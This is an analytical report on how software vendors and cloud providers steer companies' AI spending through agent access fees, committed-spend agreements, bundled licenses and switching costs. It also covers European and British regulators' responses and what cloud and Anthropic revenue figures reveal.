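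SAP was charging for access to its systems through other companies' software long before AI agents came into use. In 2017 the English High Court ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP extra license fees because sales staff and customers reached SAP's system through apps built on Salesforce. SAP had claimed more than £54 million.

Salesforce instead opened nearly all its functions to outside agents in 2026, under the name Headless 360, and then prepared to charge for their use. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) prices a standard action by the company's own agents at 20 credits. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* gives the list price as $500 per 100,000 credits, so an action costs 10 cents. The August card lists a separate charge for outside use, "Headless Platform Interaction", which is added to other charges and priced "TBA".

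That makes it hard for a company to budget for an outside agent. If Salesforce charged 10 cents a call here too, and a renewal took 12 calls, 5,000 renewals would cost $6,000, plus whatever Anthropic charges for Claude. At a tenth of that price, few companies would notice the charge. Redress Compliance, which sells help with software negotiations and so gains from customers' anxiety about fees, says Salesforce has promised 30 days' notice before billing starts. That is short notice for a company that has spent half a year building around Claude.

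In the fall, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step toward charging for each use. Customers' representatives asked why customers should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce, according to *How Salesforce’s Claude ‘Tax’ Backfired With Customers*, also in The Information. By early December, Salesforce was separating agents that serve individual business users from more autonomous ones that work for the whole company. Only the autonomous agents will use up credits on its MCP server, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports. Presumably, a company would pay nothing extra when an account manager asks Claude about one renewal, but would pay extra for an agent that works through thousands overnight.

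There is a reasonable case for some fee, because Salesforce has mostly charged by the seat and an agent can load its servers for hours without needing a seat. But the customer already pays Salesforce to store the records. Other vendors also charge for usage. 虎嗅网 reports that ServiceNow charges by the action for its "control tower", which manages agents, and that Workday charges in its own units.

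Microsoft's strongest tool may be its control over where employees use AI. In September it announced a single app to replace its separate consumer and business Copilot apps, and parts of it became generally available in November. *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) describes the app as an attempt to keep customers within a single environment. Employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic inside the app. Anthropic may earn money when they use its models, but Microsoft still controls the interface and the connection to the files. OpenAI and Anthropic have launched similar apps, but they don't own Word and Outlook or have the licenses and bundles that come with them.

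### Ways around the owner

MCP weakens the software vendors' position by making agents easier to swap. Connecting five models to 20 programs can take 100 separate adapters without a common standard, but only 25 with one, because each model and each program needs a single adapter. A company that has connected Claude to Salesforce through an MCP server can try GPT on the same server with little extra work. But MCP only standardizes the format of the messages. Somebody still has to run the server, and it can offer only what the program's vendor allows. If a startup wrote its own MCP server for SAP, SAP's policy would still apply to every call the server made.

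Model developers also offer ready-made connectors. In August 2026 Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, a plugin with 37 prebuilt sales skills, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal*. A ChatGPT version followed on December 2. Salespeople will be able to update their pipelines by talking to ChatGPT, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

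These products move the employee's working day into Claude or ChatGPT, which is a loss for Salesforce because people may stop opening its application. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Bets the Platform on Headless 360* describes Salesforce's strategy as a bet that future advantage will come from governance rather than the application itself. However, the connectors depend on Salesforce's consent, and it can change the price or terms later.

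A company can rely less on that consent by keeping its data in its own store. Many already copy records every night into a data warehouse, a database built for analysis, and can let any agent read from it. Salesforce also lets outside warehouses read data in place through its Data 360 product, for 60 credits per million rows, or about 30 cents at the list price. That fee is too low to be much of a barrier to reading the data.

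The agent can find the renewal price in the warehouse, but it still has to enter the quote in Salesforce through Salesforce's interface. A nightly copy may also miss a discount that a manager approved this morning. The company has to rebuild the permissions too, since the warehouse has no record of which salesperson may see which account. SAP's limits on extraction and Slack's ban on lasting copies are aimed at this kind of copying.

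The last route is through the ordinary screen. Some agents can read a screenshot, move the pointer and type, so they don't need an API. Signed in as the account manager, such an agent can open any record she can, including records in old software that never had an API. This is slower than a direct connection and can fail when a button moves. The log will usually show the manager's name rather than the agent's, unless the company buys the agent its own account. The software's owner can forbid automated use in the contract or cut off sessions that look automated. 虎嗅网 lists impersonation among the workarounds SAP has closed, although an agent that clicks at human speed may be hard to detect.

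### Use of the vendors' own agents

If control of data decided which vendor's agents companies used, they would mostly use those of the vendor that held their data. The evidence is patchy, partly because vendors keep changing what they count. Salesforce (2025) publicized contracts and tokens in its December 2025 results. According to Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, the company also published Agentforce revenue for four quarters, then replaced it with a count of completed tasks in December 2026.

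| Product | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | more than 9,500 paid deals by late 2025 | contracts | Salesforce |
| Salesforce Agentforce | more than $1.5 billion a year, as of the quarter to July 2026 | recurring revenue | Faisal |
| Salesforce agents and AI features | 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October 2026 | work completed | Faisal |
| SAP's own AI | 3% of customers surveyed in February 2026 | customers using it in production | 虎嗅网 |
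| Microsoft Agent 365 | nearly 40 million agents in its first two months | registrations | 虎嗅网 |

Agentforce is growing fast, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's revenue at its current rate of $11.6 billion a quarter. The count of 7.2 billion tasks is harder to interpret. It covers AI features as well as agents, and it rose from 4 billion in the previous quarter, a figure Salesforce had restated, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). At 10 cents each, the tasks would bring in $720 million a quarter, nearly twice what the last published Agentforce revenue implies, so many must be free, discounted or too small to count as billable actions.

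Microsoft's figure is even weaker evidence of use. Agent 365 is a tool for tracking agents, so a registered agent may be idle or come from another company.

SAP is the strongest evidence that holding customers' data is not enough to make them use a vendor's AI. Its customers' financial and supply records are among the hardest business data to move, yet only 3% of those in DSAG's survey used SAP's AI in production. Among companies running AI, 77% used tools from other vendors, such as Microsoft's Copilot. SAP objected to the sample size and, two months after the survey, restricted outside agents.

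## How existing cloud and software contracts direct AI spending

Large companies often buy AI from their cloud provider because they have already committed to spending money there. In a committed-spend agreement, a customer agrees to spend at least a certain amount over a set number of years in return for discounts. If spending on a model counts toward that amount, buying it may add little or nothing to what the company pays. This may be part of what executives mean when they say procurement is simpler with an established vendor. Software licenses can have a similar effect when they bundle AI with products the company wants anyway.

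### What counts toward a commitment

A company that has committed to spend $20 million a year with Amazon Web Services (AWS) will meet most of that commitment by renting computing and storage. Each big cloud provider also runs a marketplace, an online store where customers buy other firms' software and pay for it on their cloud bill. Some of those purchases count toward the customer's spending commitment.

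Microsoft's published rules on what counts toward an Azure spending commitment are generous. According to Microsoft's *Azure Consumption Commitment Benefit*, Azure's own services count automatically. The full pretax price of a partner's product also counts if the product has an "Azure benefit eligible" badge and the customer buys it through the Azure portal. The same product doesn't count if the customer buys it with a credit card in AppSource, another of Microsoft's stores, and neither does a license that the company uses on its own servers. If a company signs up for a product with monthly payments in the last month of its agreement, Microsoft counts only that month's payment.

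Google Cloud also counts 100% of eligible marketplace spending toward a customer's commitment, up to a limit. It excludes services that don't run on Google Cloud and professional services such as consulting, and it can change the list at its sole discretion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a limit of 25% of the commitment for purchases through authorized resellers. Redress Compliance, the negotiation adviser, puts the limit for software bought directly at up to 50%, and adds that marketplace purchases don't earn the discount that comes with the commitment.

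In May 2025, AWS tightened its rule on which marketplace purchases count toward a customer's spending commitment. Other firms' software now has to run entirely on AWS to count, an AWS executive told CIO Dive, because AWS wants to reward customers for using its services, directly or through a partner's product. The rule also gives software firms a reason to host their products with Amazon. Redress Compliance's *The EDP Marketplace Offset Mechanism* says marketplace purchases can cover up to 25% of a customer's annual commitment. That figure comes from an adviser, not AWS, and large customers negotiate their own terms.

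When a customer spends less than it committed to, the consequences depend on the provider and the contract. Microsoft charges for the shortfall but returns the money as Azure prepayment credit. Purchases made with that credit don't count toward a commitment, and it can't be used for partners' products. Some Microsoft agreements also set interim milestones, with a charge for each one missed. AWS agreements run for one to five years, and customers can negotiate for marketplace purchases to count, which lowers the risk of a shortfall, according to Cloud Commitment Advisory's *Including AWS Marketplace in Your EDP Discount* (2026). An AWS customer that still falls short has to check its own agreement to see what it owes and whether it gets any credit in return.

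### GPT and Claude on the three clouds

By the fall of 2026, companies could count spending on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models toward their spending commitments with all three big cloud providers, though they could not always use the models in production.

| Cloud | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Count for eligible customers, and so does Codex | Count, including when Anthropic runs the service |
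| Google Cloud | Count, but in October only for an invited group and not in production | Count, whether Google or Anthropic runs the service |
| Microsoft Azure | Should count, since Microsoft sells them as an Azure service | Count for eligible customers with an Enterprise Agreement |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) said customers could apply their use of OpenAI's models and Codex to existing commitments. OpenAI's own announcement (2026) limits this to "eligible customers" but does not define the term. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that prices on Bedrock match OpenAI's direct rates. A customer that would otherwise pay OpenAI's list price therefore pays no more per token through Amazon.

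AWS sells Claude in two main forms. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the models itself. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs them, and AWS (2026) warns that customer data is processed "outside the AWS security boundary". The Anthropic-run version still carries the "Deployed on AWS" label, and AWS Marketplace's *Claude Platform* says that spending on it counts toward existing commitments. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* advertises "dual commitment retirement", which presumably means that the same spending also counts toward a minimum the customer has promised Anthropic. A bank that chose Amazon partly to keep its data inside Amazon's environment therefore should not assume that every service on its Amazon bill keeps data there.

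Google announced its own arrangement with OpenAI on October 21. *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) confirms that customers can count spending on OpenAI's models, which Google sells through its marketplace, toward their Google Cloud commitments. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) describes an invite-only test that barred production use, so a company couldn't have used it in October to make up a large shortfall in its committed spending. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) adds that Google and OpenAI had not published prices. On October 22, Anthropic made its own version of Claude on Google Cloud generally available, and spending on it also counts toward Google Cloud commitments.

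It is fairly safe to infer from Microsoft's general rule that using OpenAI's models on Azure counts toward a customer's Azure commitment. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says directly that Claude usage does so for eligible customers with a Microsoft Enterprise Agreement, the standard contract for large buyers. Microsoft also sells a separate Agent Pre-Purchase Plan for prepaying for AI services. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, this plan covers Microsoft's own metered services and Copilot credits, but not Claude. A company with only an Azure commitment can therefore choose between GPT and Claude without considering which one counts toward it, but a company that has paid into the plan must pay for Claude separately.

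Apart from arrangements like that plan, commitments help the cloud provider much more as a seller of models than as a maker of them. Amazon gets the customer's $4 million whether the customer runs GPT, Claude or Amazon's own Nova.

### A shortfall can make a model free

Suppose a firm will fall $5 million short of its cloud spending commitment this year. It also wants to use a model that would cost $4 million at list price, and the developer offers 20% off if the firm buys directly. Assume for now that the firm gets nothing in return for a shortfall payment, and that every dollar spent on the model through the cloud counts toward the commitment.

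| Choice | Paid for the model | Shortfall payment | Total | Added by using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | $0 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | – |
| Through the cloud | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | $0 |
| Directly, at 20% off | $3.2 million | $5.0 million | $8.2 million | $3.2 million |

Buying the model through the cloud adds nothing to the firm's cash costs, because the firm would have owed the $4 million anyway. Buying it directly from the developer adds $3.2 million, so the developer would have to give the model away to match the cloud.

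But if the firm will meet its commitment without the model, it should cost less to buy the model directly. The price is $3.2 million directly and $4 million through the cloud, a saving of $800,000.

Buying through the cloud costs less if it reduces the firm's shortfall payment by more than the $800,000 discount it gives up. A firm facing a shortfall of only $1 million would pay an extra $3 million through the cloud, compared with $3.2 million if it bought directly.

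A cap on marketplace purchases can undo this. Suppose the firm's annual commitment is $20 million, and the provider lets marketplace purchases cover up to a quarter of it, or $5 million. If the firm has already bought $4.5 million of other software there, only $500,000 of its model use will count. Buying the model through the cloud then adds $3.5 million to the firm's spending, and the direct offer is cheaper. The announcements for GPT and Claude mention no caps, so a buyer has to check its own contract for one.

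The other assumption, that a shortfall payment buys nothing, is wrong for Azure. The firm would get a $5 million credit if it bought the model directly and $1 million if it bought through Azure. If it could spend all of the credit on computing it needs next year, the credit would be worth nearly its face value and buying directly would cost less. With these numbers, the two choices cost the same if the firm values a dollar of credit at 80 cents. A firm with a new commitment might well value it at less, because purchases made with the credit don't count toward the new minimum.

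The example also assumes that the firm needs $4 million of model use. A department that hears the tokens are free may use more than it needs, and at renewal the provider can cite the fully used commitment as evidence that the firm should sign for at least as much again. Many companies also won't have any unspent commitment to use up. A firm whose AI use is growing quickly may pass its minimum well before the year ends. Each dollar after that adds to its total spending, so a discount from OpenAI or Anthropic is worth taking.

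### Microsoft's bundle and what it charges separately

Vendors can also make AI look free by bundling it with office software. In May 2026 Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 E7, a license for large companies listed at $99 per user per month. It combines E5, previously the top license, with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the agent-tracking tool Agent 365, and the Entra Suite of sign-in and access controls. E5 alone has listed at $60 since July. Copilot was $30, Agent 365 $15 and Entra Suite $12, so the bundle takes 15% off the combined price of $117.

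The discount on Copilot can be much larger. A company that wants everything in the bundle except Copilot would pay $87, so moving to E7 adds Copilot for $12. A competitor with an equally good assistant would have to charge less than that, even though Copilot's list price is $30. But for a company that wants only E5 and Copilot, E7 costs $9 more than buying the two separately. The bundle is therefore most effective with companies that already expect to need Microsoft's tools for controlling agents. Once a company has bought E7 for all its staff, it has already paid for Copilot, so an outside assistant has to add enough beyond Copilot to justify its full price.

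Employees without a paid Copilot license can still use Copilot Chat, which comes with business versions of Microsoft 365, but in November 2026 Microsoft began to limit that as well. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds, which can change during the day, and that administrators can neither see nor adjust them. An employee who reaches the limit may get a message about upgrading, and Microsoft tells its resellers that such people are "strong candidates" for a paid license. The limits may well produce sales, but they also give employees who have always used the free tool a reason to compare it with ChatGPT or Claude.

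A paid Copilot license no longer covers every use. Millward (2026) explains in *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that the subscription includes everyday tasks, such as summarizing a document, while services like Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer jobs, use credits that cost one cent each. The number of credits depends on the model, the running time, the amount of context and the actions involved. Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 seats, costs $18 to $32 per user per month, depending on the package.

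Microsoft planned to make this billing the default for new Copilot Business subscriptions bought through its partners, with a cap of 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. According to Millward (2026), *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, Microsoft estimates that this would cover, among other things, meeting preparation, inbox sorting and a sales review every week, plus two responses to requests for proposals. An employee on the $32 package who reached the cap would cost $72. The reseller can change the cap or set it to zero. Microsoft has since postponed the default again, to between January and March 2027.

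Metered billing weakens the bundle because a customer that pays for each job can compare Copilot's price with a competitor's. A reseller told Millward that some clients' employees, often people he would never have expected, hit their quotas a week into the month and kept asking for more. Copilot's cost then varies from month to month, which many companies buy per-seat licenses to avoid. However, Microsoft plans to create an Azure subscription automatically for new Copilot Business customers that don't have one, so a small firm that signs up for an office assistant will also become a cloud customer.

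Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reports that since December companies can also buy Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and that Microsoft has closed the old add-on license to new orders, though existing customers can renew it. A company that uses Google's email and documents could now buy Copilot, but it would benefit less because much of Copilot's advantage comes from finding things in a company's Microsoft files. Microsoft seems to want to sell discounted bundles to its largest customers and use standalone Copilot to reach everyone else.

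### When it pays to switch

A company that is unhappy with its supplier has to decide whether a better one is worth the trouble of moving. The rule is to switch when the present value of the yearly gains exceeds the one-time switching cost. Present value means that the company counts a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today. If the gain is G a year, the discount rate is r and the switching cost is S, the company should move when

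G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … > S,

with one term for each year that the gain lasts. G can include lower prices, better answers or less staff time, as long as the company can put a figure on them.

What S includes depends on what the company changes. A hypothetical firm whose assistant runs on GPT through Amazon Bedrock could switch to Claude on the same platform, or keep GPT and move everything to Azure.

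| One-time cost | New model, same platform | New cloud, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | $15,000 | $0 |
| Rerunning and repairing tests | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Rebuilding integrations | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Moving 100 terabytes of data | $0 | $8,000 |
| Running both systems during the move | $0 | $72,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $400,000 |

When the firm changes models, it rewrites its prompts because instructions that worked well with GPT may make Claude's answers confused or too wordy. It also has to rerun its test questions and have someone check the answers that changed. The document store, the sign-in system and the logs stay where they are. When the firm changes clouds, the prompts can mostly stay the same, but engineers have to rebuild the connections to all of those systems. The $8,000 is roughly AWS's US list price for sending 100 terabytes out of its data centers.

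With a discount rate of 10% and gains that last three years, the firm should change models if it expects to gain more than about $24,000 a year, and change clouds if it expects to gain more than about $161,000 a year. Removing the data-transfer fee would lower the threshold for changing clouds to $158,000, which would rarely change the decision. The fee would matter much more to a firm with far more data and simpler software.

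If Claude would save the firm $50,000 a year, the present value over three years is about $124,000, well above the $60,000 cost of moving. But three years is a long time for a model to stay ahead. If OpenAI catches up after one year, the savings are worth only about $45,000, and the firm should have stayed. This is a good reason to spend money on tests that work with any model, because although the first switch is expensive, the next one may take a few days.

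Some products make it harder to switch models, even within one platform. Bedrock's Managed Agents, for example, run on OpenAI's "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of long tasks. A firm that built its agents on that harness would probably have to rebuild them to use Claude, and a firm that relied on Anthropic's own agent service would have the same problem switching to OpenAI's models. A simple program that sends a question and receives an answer is much easier to move.

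The table also omits any shortfall on a spending commitment, which would be the largest cost for some firms. If the firm still owed AWS $5 million under its commitment when it left for Azure, the shortfall would be more than ten times all the other costs combined. Even a firm that stays until its commitment ends has to time the move well, because what it spends with the new provider during the changeover doesn't count toward the old minimum.

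### What European and British regulators have done

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave their provider. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Since January 2024, a provider has been allowed to charge only its own costs for the switch. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for switching at all, including for moving data out.

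That will help companies with a lot of data less than it might seem, because by March 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all dropped data-transfer fees for customers leaving their clouds. Many companies want to use two clouds at once, for instance to keep their files on AWS and send them to a model on Azure. The Act still lets providers recover the cost of those transfers after January 2027. Google went further than the Act requires in September 2025 and stopped charging customers in the EU and Britain for them. Microsoft offered them to EU customers at cost, while AWS offered reduced rates on request.

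The Act's definition of switching charges also leaves out early-termination penalties. A company that breaks a three-year commitment after two years may still owe the rest, depending on its contract. It could challenge a very large penalty because the Act separately bans contractual obstacles to switching, but that ban is general and doesn't clearly cover penalties. For the invented firm above, the law abolishes the $8,000 and probably leaves the $5 million. It can do little about the $300,000 of engineering work, though it requires providers to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in common formats.

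Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year, partly because of data-transfer fees and technical barriers. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition through its licensing of products such as Windows Server and SQL Server, which can cost more to run on AWS or Google Cloud than on Azure.

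The CMA also examined committed-spend agreements and did not find that they harmed competition. This is consistent with the example of the $5 million shortfall, because one firm may be tied to its provider this year while competitors can still compete for enough other customers and contracts coming up for renewal. But the CMA was studying competition between clouds, which is a somewhat different question from whether commitments make it harder for a model developer to sell directly. It also gathered most of its evidence before OpenAI's models were available on AWS or Google Cloud.

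Microsoft said that the CMA had missed how quickly AI was changing the market, and complained that the regulator's recommendations didn't cover Google. Amazon said that the evidence showed strong competition and that intervention wasn't justified. Google, which had campaigned against Microsoft's licensing for years, welcomed the CMA's finding on that licensing.

The inquiry had recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation that lets it impose rules on a particular firm. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted promises from the two companies to act on data-transfer fees and to make their services work better with others. It also announced a strategic market status investigation, to begin in May, only into Microsoft's business software. The investigation covers Windows, Office and Teams as well as Copilot, so it concerns bundling more directly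 than the cloud inquiry did. By law the CMA normally has nine months to finish, which would put a decision in early 2027.

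## What sales and usage figures show about who is winning

If existing contracts, stored data and bundled software help established vendors sell AI, their revenue should show it. Revenue at all three big cloud providers grew very quickly between July and September 2026. But these figures combine companies' AI use with ordinary computing and very large purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. They therefore give only a rough idea of what a bank or a manufacturer is buying.

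### The cloud results

Azure revenue rose 48%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Microsoft also gave a quarterly dollar figure for Azure for the first time, $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). AWS grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). Google Cloud doubled in size. Its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*).

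| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth in a year | Revenue added, worked out from the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.6 billion |

These businesses are not quite comparable. Google Cloud includes Workspace, Google's email and office software, while Microsoft counts its office software separately from Azure. Google also sells complete systems built around its TPU chips, which were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic is one of the largest users of those chips, and its demand for them doesn't show whether banks prefer Gemini.

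Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's October earnings call that AWS's core computing and storage revenue was also growing, at its fastest rate in years, according to 鲍's Chinese account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy argues that AI causes some of this growth, because customers want to run models close to their data and agents also need ordinary processors and storage. His explanation fits what companies say about integration, but some of the work would have moved to the cloud anyway.

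### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter, or about 11%, as GeekWire's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing. The sum covers all the commercial arrangements between the two companies. OpenAI buys Azure services to train and run its models, and it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft earned from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 had the same two components, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports.

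OpenAI's payments allow a rough estimate of how much it contributed to Azure's growth. The $24.1 billion averages about $6 billion a quarter. If the payments rose during that year, as seems likely, OpenAI paid less than $6 billion in the September quarter of 2025, so its payments have grown by more than $4 billion since. Azure as a whole grew by $10.8 billion. If all of OpenAI's payments counted as Azure revenue, other customers' spending on Azure grew by at most 41%, and by only 26% if OpenAI paid $4 billion in the September 2025 quarter. These percentages would change if Microsoft records the revenue share elsewhere, but either would be very good for a business of Azure's size.

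Microsoft's AI revenue is much more concentrated. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, August 2026) described an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of this revenue to OpenAI. That seems plausible. In early 2026, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, and the yearly total of $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that. Comparing a yearly total with a rate at one moment is loose, but it would leave only about $13 billion a year from all of Microsoft's other AI customers.

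OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are also a poor measure of what OpenAI's customers spend. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference. Some of that money bought computing for future models. Demand for those models may later justify the spending, but it raises Azure's revenue now whether or not they sell well.

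### Who signed the backlogs

Contracted backlog is revenue that customers have signed for but the supplier has not yet earned. At the end of September, Microsoft's was $677 billion, up 73% in a year. Amazon reported $578 billion for AWS, more than double the figure a year earlier.

Most of the increase in Microsoft's backlog came from OpenAI. The backlog was $392 billion in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. In October OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and by the end of December the backlog had reached $625 billion. It grew by $233 billion in that quarter and by only $52 billion in the next nine months. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the total. If OpenAI has signed nothing large since then, its share is now probably around 40%.

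That still leaves roughly $400 billion from other customers, about as much as the entire backlog a year earlier. But these contracts cover office software, databases and ordinary computing as well as AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI those customers have agreed to buy.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for a very large part of Amazon's backlog, which Jassy described as diversified. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS and added $100 billion in February 2026. These commitments total $248 billion, or 43% of the backlog, before subtracting what Amazon has already delivered, though Amazon may not count all of this as backlog. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft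 together total at least $269 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), so roughly $160 billion of that is committed to Google and Microsoft.

Nadella criticized this kind of dependence on a few customers during Microsoft's October earnings call, saying that selling to "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" is "not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft has an unusually broad range of customers, but its largest accounts for a ninth of its revenue and a much larger share of its backlog.

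The developers' customers have made much shorter commitments. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay much of this however little customers use Claude (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*). Its own backlog in June was about $10.8 billion, then less than three months of revenue. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them lower token prices in return for multi-year minimum commitments, much as the cloud providers do. Until more of them accept, the cloud providers' long contracts with Anthropic depend partly on customers who are free to leave.

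### A rival's sale can make a cloud grow

Azure's revenue can go up even when Microsoft loses a Copilot customer. Suppose a bank stops paying for Copilot and spends $1 million on ChatGPT, bought directly from OpenAI. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of the $1 million and may rent more Azure computing to answer the bank's questions.

If the bank instead uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon keeps the customer relationship and a fee, and Anthropic gets most of the money. Cloud sales grow in these cases and also when the bank chooses the cloud provider's own AI. The growth is therefore good evidence that established vendors are winning as suppliers of computing, but weak evidence that companies prefer the vendors' own models or applications.

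Bedrock's figures are closer to a measure of how much companies use AI. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold in a year, and the total number of tokens it processed rose nearly 17-fold, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, though Amazon gave no revenue figure. The growth in tokens overstates the growth in spending. If Fortune 500 companies' token use grew at the same rate as everyone else's, they were paying about 60% less per token than a year before. Token use also depends on the task, since a coding agent that reads the same files repeatedly uses far more tokens than an employee asking a question.

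Jassy also said that running models, as opposed to training them, brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. That suggests people are using the models, but it doesn't show who the buyers are, because Anthropic is also running a model when it rents AWS servers to answer its direct customers.

Much of Bedrock's success comes from other firms' models. Amazon says that use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock has grown quickly since it added them, and Jassy expects six to eight leading models to coexist, with most companies using several. Companies that want to switch among models have a good reason to buy them through a platform such as Bedrock, and Amazon then benefits whichever models they choose.

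### How Anthropic reaches its customers

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, and its accounts are the best evidence of how a model developer sells to companies. Herrera and Kahn report revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, of which about $13.1 billion came from business customers paying by use. That is more than Microsoft seems to have been earning in a full year from AI customers other than OpenAI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, about half of Azure's.

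Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reports. Reuters had earlier obtained a confidential version of the filing. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a summary of that version in Chinese by 龙, gives the share sold through Amazon and Google as 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share sold through cloud providers therefore rose steeply and then leveled off, while Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast.

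The clouds' share is probably higher for business customers alone. If nearly all sales through clouds were to businesses paying by use, they came to about $7.8 billion of the $13.1 billion, or 60%. Even the most successful of the newer vendors seems to make more than half of these sales through established cloud providers. The other 40% came to more than $5 billion in six months, so many companies were willing to buy directly.

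Anthropic and OpenAI record cloud sales differently, which makes their revenue hard to compare. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic uses gross accounting, counting the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses net accounting for some partner sales, counting only the share it keeps. The choice depends on who controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the main party because it sets the price and provides the service.

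According to Reuters, OpenAI has told investors that this treatment inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales, or about 16 cents per dollar. At that rate, fees on cloud sales in the first half of 2026 would be about $1.25 billion, and net accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the period from $16.3 billion to about $15 billion. The difference could well reach billions over a full year, as OpenAI says, but it is too small to change the general picture of Anthropic's growth.

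OpenAI's business sales are harder to establish. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI said that it was taking in $2 billion a month and that more than 40% of this came from businesses, which puts its business revenue at roughly $2.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total revenue in the same quarter can be estimated from its later growth at about $4.7 billion. If 80% of that came from businesses, as it did over the half-year, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from them, considerably more than OpenAI. But OpenAI's figure leaves out part of what companies pay for GPT through partners, so companies may have been spending more on its models than this comparison suggests.

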